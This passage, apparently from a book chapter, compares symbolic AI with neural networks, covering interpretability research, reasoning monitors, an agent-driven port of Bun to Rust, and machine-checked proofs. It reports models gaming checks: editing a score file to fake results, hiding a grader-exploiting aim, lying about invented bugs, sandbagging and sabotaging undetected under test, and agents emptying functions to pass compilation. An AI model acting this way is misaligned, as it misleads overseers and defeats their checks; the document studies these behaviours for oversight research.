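A network with ten inputs, one layer of 20 units and one output has only 241 adjustable numbers, but it can have up to 616,666 regions, each with its own rule. Each rule could need up to 20 conditions and a formula with 11 numbers, and reading them all at one rule a second would take a week. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that even counting the regions exactly, with a single layer of such units, is at least as hard as counting the solutions to some notoriously difficult puzzles,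 so there is probably no fast general method.

### Why the rewriting makes nothing clearer

The seven rules for the bank are short enough to read, but they don't explain the scores either. An applicant with savings of $20,000 gets a score of 2 with an income of $40,000, but only 1 with an income of $50,000. The last rule specifies this drop exactly but includes no reason for it, much like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline.

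Here the network is more helpful than the rules. In the network, a reader can see that the score falls because of unit C, whose effect is spread over three formulas in the rules. To stop penalising richer applicants, an engineer could change one weight in the network, but with the rule version would have to edit three rules.

The conversion also works in the other direction. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that every decision tree has an equivalent three-layer network of a certain restricted type, and that every network of this type has an equivalent tree. The tree that baffled the chess master at Edinburgh could therefore be converted into a neural network that gives the same verdicts, though he would presumably find it no easier to understand.

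Engineers may still have good reasons to convert a network into a decision tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a method that splits on one unit at a time and leaves out branches that no input can reach, like the missing eighth rule. The resulting tree is smaller and still matches the network exactly, but it may be far too large for a person to follow.

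Researchers who wanted readable rules usually accepted an approximation. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) quotes a definition of rule extraction that requires a comprehensible description which "closely approximates" the network's behaviour. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies to such descriptions, and they may not be readable either. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) warns that merging the rules for successive layers can make them incomprehensible and redundant. Rules that test one input at a time can become intractably numerous, because the boundaries in a network usually run diagonally, as unit C's does.

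Much of the opacity therefore comes from size, which makes a system hard to follow in either notation. Training adds another difficulty, because nobody chooses what the units in a trained network stand for and researchers have to find out afterwards. For XCON, by contrast, McDermott chose the terms that his rules used, such as backplanes and circuit boards.

### An algorithm recovered from a network

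Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure that a network's weights implement. They look for regular patterns in the weights and in the activity of the units, propose a procedure that would produce those patterns, and alter parts of the network to check whether its answers change as expected.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early success in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is one full circuit plus 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right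 too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

One could describe the finished network with 12,769 rules, such as "if the numbers are 50 and 80, answer 17". Nanda and colleagues found a much better description:

1. The network represents each number as a position on a wheel. On one wheel, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the two rotations, using the standard trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. After 50 steps and then 80, the wheel is 12/113 of a turn past its starting point.
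3. It compares this position with the position for every possible answer. Seventeen steps also end at 12/113, so 17 matches exactly.

One wheel is not enough, because 25 ends at 11/113, almost the same place as the correct answer, 17. The network therefore uses five wheels, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 113ths of a turn. On the second wheel, 17 and 25 are nearly opposite each other. If a perfect match on a wheel scores 1 and the opposite position scores −1, then across all five wheels 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4. The real network gives the wheels somewhat different weights but works the same way.

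Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence for this account. In the layer that does most of the trigonometry, formulas that each involved a single wheel described 433 of the 512 units well. Replacing those units with the formulas raised the network's error by only 3 per cent and did not affect its accuracy. Removing any one of the five wheels from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five wheels cut the error by 70 per cent.

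They could also explain the sudden improvement. The wheels had started to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network did better on new pairs. The jump came when training removed what was left of the memorised answers. But they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

This is a rare case in which people can explain and predict nearly everything a trained network does. It also shows that even small networks can be hard to understand. This one had roughly 227,000 adjustable numbers and did a task that a programmer could code in one line. Nanda and colleagues said their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and would need automation to work on larger models.

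Their result also did not settle how networks in general do this kind of addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that researchers found different procedures when they changed the training settings, and that a simpler type of network used many more wheels. Three years after the original paper, researchers were still working out how a two-layer network combines the wheels and why training produces them, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

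### Tracing steps in a language model

A language model is much harder to take apart, partly because its units tend to serve several unrelated purposes. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic dealt with this by studying a substitute. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models:

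1. They trained a replacement model to imitate the original's units with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. For a particular prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer. The result is an attribution graph. It also includes "error nodes", which stand for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.
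3. They removed the less important parts of the graph and grouped related features by hand.
4. They suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the graph implied.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and another that combined Texas with "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. Together, the two paths resemble the chain of reasons MYCIN gave in answer to HOW, except that the researchers had to reconstruct this chain and name its steps themselves.

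The researchers also tried a medical example. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, the model suggested asking about disturbed vision, which fits pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. They warned that one simple case did not justify trusting the model's medical answers without an expert.

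Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they had found only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model faithfully. Size had also been a problem for symbolic systems, although XCON's engineers at least started with readable rules.

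One success also showed why people can't simply ask the model how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and one that worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. MYCIN's traces could not misreport its method in this way, because they listed the rules it had used.

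In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind that included Nanda reported negative results with sparse autoencoders, a related way of splitting a network's activity into features. The features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity, and the team gave this line of research a lower priority. The comparison covers one practical use, and features may still help researchers who do not yet know what they are looking for.

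### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to inspect a model that takes less work, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate which patterns of internal activity make the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later, and average this over a thousand texts so that the result does not depend on any particular sentence. They can then list the words the model is most disposed to use at each point in its processing, even if it never writes them. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses.

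Typically, about 25 such words were strongly active at once. When the researchers suppressed the strongest ones, the model could still write fluently and classify text, but it lost most of its ability to solve problems that needed an unwritten intermediate step. The lens therefore seems to capture something the model uses to reason.

It can also reveal things that are missing from the answer. In one test, a model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. While it was writing the false figures, "manipulation" appeared on the list. Another model had been trained to exploit known biases in an automatic grader and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on its lists even for unrelated prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared for an otherwise similar model without the hidden aim.

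This is more useful for supervision than a graph that takes an expert an hour or two to interpret. But the lens misses concepts that have no single-word name, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Well-practised behaviour may also bypass these words. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the words would detect every harmful plan.

### Are minds too complex to write down?

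Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, would expect such tools to find no simple plan of a mind. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers who build human knowledge into their programs make quick progress but then get stuck, and others overtake them with general methods of search and learning that improve as computers get faster. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

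Cyc is strong evidence for Sutton's view, because it never learned to read ordinary text, while language models can read it without anyone having stated the rules of English. The large graphs behind simple answers also fit his view. But the five wheels show that what a network learns is not always too complex to describe. A person could write that procedure down, although nobody had done so before training. Sutton's argument is mainly about how to build capable systems, and researchers can accept it and still hope to understand the results later.

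Success without hand-written rules also bears on Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system. A defender could answer that the Texas features are symbols in their sense, since they make the model's behaviour depend on Texas and researchers can swap them for other features. This answer preserves the claim that a symbol system is necessary, but makes the claim much weaker. If symbols can arise in training without anyone designing them, the claim is no longer a reason to write programs as rules.

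### Are explicit designs safer?

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a practical reason to prefer explicit designs in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014). They imagined a bank that uses a learning program to assess mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues, claiming the program discriminates by race. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it favours one group. With a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses applicants' addresses, which can indicate race indirectly.

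Luke Muehlhauser discussed the same preference in "Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems" (2013), written when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He reported the common view that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones. He wrote that a system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a statistical network with 200 nodes, but that it was unclear whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each.

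The evidence justifies his doubt. Quinlan's decision tree had only 177 nodes and was unreadable to an expert, and converting a network with 20 units into rules can produce hundreds of thousands of them. The argument is much stronger for a small model whose inputs have plain meanings, which is the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky's auditor would need. It also holds to some extent for larger systems, since XCON's engineers could usually trace a fault to its source, whereas attribution graphs are helpful for only a minority of prompts. But people can choose an explicit design only if it can do the job, and nobody has built one that competes with neural networks at translation or open-ended conversation.

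Some researchers look for a compromise by making the networks easier to inspect. In "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, they isolated small circuits that people could follow. Greater sparsity made the models easier to read but less capable, the same trade-off Michie had expected. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

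### Can training give control without understanding?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" that developers don't need to understand a network fully to control it. They called networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every weight. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the behaviour developers want, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Parents and teachers have no such access to a child's brain, yet they often pass on their values. Developers can also copy a model, test it in thousands of situations and go back to an earlier version.

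Gurnee and colleagues provide some support for this. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reasons based on ethical principles, but did not train it on the tasks themselves. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work. On a scale from 0 for full admission to 1 for an outright lie, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the ethical words that training had made more active, the score rose to 0.22. They had designed the training around their account of how the model reasons, so in this case partial understanding led to better control.

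The same paper also describes a failure to correct a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more generally untrustworthy. Further safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still behaved badly when it worked on code. Developers who had tested only conversations would have believed they had corrected it. In other experiments, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that a model had recognised a test, and suppressing them could bring out harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of control than Belrose and Pope's argument requires, unless developers can tell why the model behaved well.

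OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor the text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within its authorised limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But its written reasoning was harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed account in which OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

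According to OpenAI, Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and emphasised that most of this evidence came from tests in which people had asked it to avoid detection.

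If both sets of results are right, training improved Astra's behaviour while making its reasoning harder for people to check. This is consistent with Belrose and Pope's position, but it leaves developers more dependent on tests of behaviour, and in this case OpenAI was testing its own product. The company concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning.

Astra's design may make later models harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses a "looped" transformer, which sends information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety researchers told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,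 urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

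## Programs and proofs written by AI systems

Besides written reasoning, language models produce programs and mathematical proofs, which are as explicit as anything in symbolic AI. Someone who cannot understand how a network works may still be able to check what it has written, either by reading it or by running another program. In this new form of the founders' belief, the explicit rules are the machine's output, and people hope to stay in control by verifying them. Verification is difficult because models now write code much faster than anyone can read it.

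### Porting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when a program has finished with it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes.

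In May 2026 Sumner had AI agents translate the whole of Bun, 535,496 lines of Zig, into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each stored item had to stay in memory.
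2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation. Two others, which could not see the first agent's reasoning, looked for ways in which it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections.
4. None of the resulting code worked. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and 64 agents fixed them in parallel. They then dealt with crashes and failed tests, again with two reviewers for each fix.

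At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. For example, he had told them to get the code to compile, and some replaced functions that contained errors with empty ones, adding long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. This is very close to what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker, a machine that people could redirect with a sentence. But empty functions compile, so the agents had followed Sumner's original instruction. He had to read their output to find out that they had missed its purpose.

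### What the tests established

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests compared what Bun did with what it should have done nearly 1.4 million times. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all six platforms, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

The tests show that the new program behaves as expected in the cases they cover. They missed at least 19 new faults, most of which came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. In the Zig version, one "assert" statement added a file to a list and checked that it was in the right position. The agents used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of the finished program along with its contents. The finished program therefore no longer added the file, though the version that developers use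 for testing still worked. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed this.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asked why tests that had failed to catch so many bugs in the old program should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, but the question is fair. Bugs had survived in the old program in situations that no test covered, and new ones could survive in the same places. Sumner had other checks besides the tests. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors whether or not a test would reveal them, although about 4 per cent of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its rules. The reviewing agents also caught mistakes, including one that would have released memory while another part of the program was still using it. But they were copies of the model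 that wrote the code, so they may have missed some of the same mistakes that it did.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is encouraging. Prisma, which runs its customers' software on Bun, reproduced a serious memory leak in the old version and found that the Rust version did not have it. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the Rust version was already running on many computers in July. Bun (2026) released it to everyone as version 1.4 in August.

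Agents reviewed every line, and Sumner read "a lot of the code" himself, but he does not claim that any person read all of it. The merge added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would have needed 70 days to finish.

Sumner argues that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new, because the agents translated it literally. This is plausible for now, but that understanding comes from the Zig version, and his team plans to rewrite the translation in a more natural Rust style. When agents write a program from scratch, its owners have no earlier version to learn from. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the method needs an engineer who knows the program very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Many of the old systems that worried Weizenbaum probably had neither such an engineer nor such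 tests.

### Less reading by people

Reviewers elsewhere are also falling behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double the number of changes they merged. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

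| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

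The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not increase. He and his colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. It also doesn't measure whether anyone at the company could explain the code. Weizenbaum had blamed incomprehensible systems on years of patches by programmers who had since left, but a company that merges code without reading it closely can stop understanding a system while all its programmers are still there. The study covers one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and let engineers use it without limit, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

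### What a proof checker certifies

Testing covers only some cases, but a proof can cover all of them. Formal verification means giving a computer a precise specification and a proof that a program satisfies it, and having the computer check every step. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, does this for mathematics and for software. A complete Lean proof can be as short as two lines:

```
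theorem never_in_debt (income spending : Nat) : 0 ≤ income - spending :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The first line is the statement that, for any income and any spending, income minus spending is at least zero. `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards. The second line proves the statement by citing a theorem in Lean's library that zero is less than or equal to every whole number. Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that makes the final check, confirms that the theorem fits the statement and accepts the proof.

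Lean appears to have certified that nobody can ever be in debt. The proof is valid, but it uses natural numbers, and Lean's subtraction for these stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean would have rejected the proof if the author had used `Int`, which includes negative numbers. The kernel certifies that the second line proves the first, but a person still has to judge whether the first line means what its author intended. The four axioms about a loaded gun had a similar problem, because the deductions were correct but started from statements that were not the ones their authors needed.

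This division of labour is still useful, because a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, however long, and study only the statement and the definitions it uses. But authors can leave gaps in a Lean proof with the placeholder `sorry`, or add their own axioms. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that newcomers may trust an AI-written proof simply because it compiles. To prevent this, gasstationmanager proposes keeping the theorem statements in separate files and having independent tools check each proof against them.

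### Two hundred terabytes

Mathematicians had already had to judge a proof that nobody could read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that one cannot colour every positive whole number red or blue without making some Pythagorean triple all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². A colouring that avoids this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but impossible once 7,825 is included.

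The colouring can fail when two triples share a number. The squares of 625 and 7,800 add up to the square of 7,825, and so do the squares of 5,180 and 5,865. If 625 and 7,800 are both red and 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, 7,825 cannot be either colour. The program had to show that every acceptable colouring of the smaller numbers leads to a conflict of this sort. It divided the problem into about a million cases and ruled them out in two days on a supercomputer. The resulting proof took up 200 terabytes, enough to fill about 67 billion pages at 3,000 characters a page.

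A separate program checked the proof's steps. Other researchers later used the proof checker Coq to verify that the logical formula correctly represented the question about colours. Thompson's chess table was harder to check, because the only known way to check such a table was to build another. Like the table, though, the proof contains no general reason for the answer, so nobody can learn from it why the limit is 7,825.

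People often expect a proof to show that a stated property holds, that it is the right property, and why it holds. The 200-terabyte proof shows that its stated property holds, and the work in Coq did much to show that this was the right property, but neither gives insight into why it holds. The two-line proof about debt fully assures a reader that its stated property holds and even gives insight into why, but it is the wrong property.

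### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

AI companies began to publish research mathematics on a large scale in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company had supplied gap-free Lean proofs of all ten. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation into Lean needed to read only twelve statements instead of the 249-page manuscript. The accompanying file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human experts had not yet confirmed that the statements were the right ones.

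The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and most took about three hours of computing each. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

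A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The company also revised 14 others, some because the statement or its assumptions needed correcting. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, which is a good reason to formalise the remaining proofs.

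OpenAI told reporters that it had found these problems in an internal audit, and outsiders had established very little in the first days. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Lee, who described a senior colleague's attempt to read a manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. This one reaction shows that a specialist can have a whole argument in front of him and learn nothing from it, though it does not show that the proof is wrong.

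In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. When a proof is formalised, experts need to read only the statements and definitions, but they still have to read the proofs for more than half of the main October results.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers want to use machine-checked proofs to control AI systems themselves. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in their 2023 paper "Provably safe systems". Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, so people could have a powerful, untrusted AI search for the proof while they relied only on a small, simple checker. However intelligent the AI is, it can't make a false statement provable. Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that researchers would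 extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that they could verify, much as Nanda and her colleagues extracted a procedure for clock arithmetic.

David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a general framework in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). The framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

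A simple invented case is a warehouse robot that travels at up to 2 metres a second and detects anyone within 6 metres:

- **World model:** the robot takes half a second to react and then loses 2 metres a second of speed every second. Nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres a second.
- **Specification:** the robot must never be moving when it is within half a metre of a person.
- **Verifier:** it checks a proof that the control program obeys the specification in every situation the model allows.

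In the worst case, a person walks straight towards the robot. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop, covering 1 metre before it reacts and another while it brakes. The person covers 3 metres in that time, so the gap shrinks from 6 metres to 1 and the specification holds.

### Dickson's objection

In his 2024 essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, and apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. If someone spills oil on the warehouse floor and the brakes become half as effective, the robot needs 2.5 seconds and 3 metres to stop. The person covers 5 metres in that time, and they collide. The proof is still valid because it did not cover oily floors.

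An engineer can add oil to the model of a warehouse, but Dickson was more concerned with the threats that advocates of the approach most want to rule out, such as an AI that designs a dangerous virus. To prove that a molecule is harmless, researchers would need an accurate model of its effects on the human body, along with detailed measurements of the bodies and surroundings involved. He thought nobody was close to having either, and doubted that AI would change this soon enough to help.

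Advocates reply that the model can be inexact if it errs on the side of caution. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, made this argument in a response to critics in January 2025. A designer who doesn't know whether the floor will be oily can assume that it always is. With the weaker brakes, the warehouse robot meets its specification if it never exceeds 1.4 metres a second. That limit makes the robot slower, and each further precaution, such as allowing for people who run, would slow it further. Advocates also propose monitoring a system while it operates and switching to a simpler, safer program when events depart from the model.

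These replies work well where engineers can set generous limits on what might happen and still have a useful machine. They are much less convincing for the virus. Nobody knows how to set such limits on the effects of a new molecule without forbidding nearly every new molecule, which a laboratory seeking new medicines would not accept. Advocates can still use proofs for more modest guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences from an approved list. The proof would cover only the machine's behaviour, so people would still have to decide by other means which sequences belong on the list.

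### Cheaper proofs, harder specifications

Proofs have become far easier to produce since Dickson wrote. In "A benchmark for vericoding" (2025), a group that included Tegmark asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on 27 per cent in Lean. By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing complete Lean proofs of research results, so the figure for Lean is probably well out of date. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, lists a 900,009-line collection whose maintainers have replaced human review with automatic checks and the judgement of language models.

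All these results are about mathematics or software, where people can state the subject matter exactly. They weaken the objection that proofs would take too much work, but they don't address Dickson's main point about the physical world. Correct specifications have also been difficult to write in software. VERINA, a 2025 benchmark, tested models separately on writing the code, the specification and the proof. The best model's specifications were right only about half the time, and its proofs succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The checker rejects a failed proof, but it accepts a valid proof that code meets a wrong specification, so the result looks like a success.

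Nobody had a complete formal specification for a program like Bun. The agents used the old program as their standard, even though users had been reporting its bugs for years. A specification can also leave out most of what people want. The warehouse robot's specification includes nothing about deliveries, so a robot that never moves would satisfy it, much as EURISKO avoided errors by doing nothing all night.

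Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, values mathematics partly because it lets people tell an AI system exactly what they want and check that they are getting it. But in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025), he adds that "we often don't know what we want". He imagines a mayor who asks an AI to design a bridge. Engineers can check the calculations to see whether it will stand up. The town must first decide whether the bridge should have paths for walkers and cyclists, how much traffic it should carry and whose neighbourhood it should pass through, and the residents may change their minds about all of this after seeing the first design.
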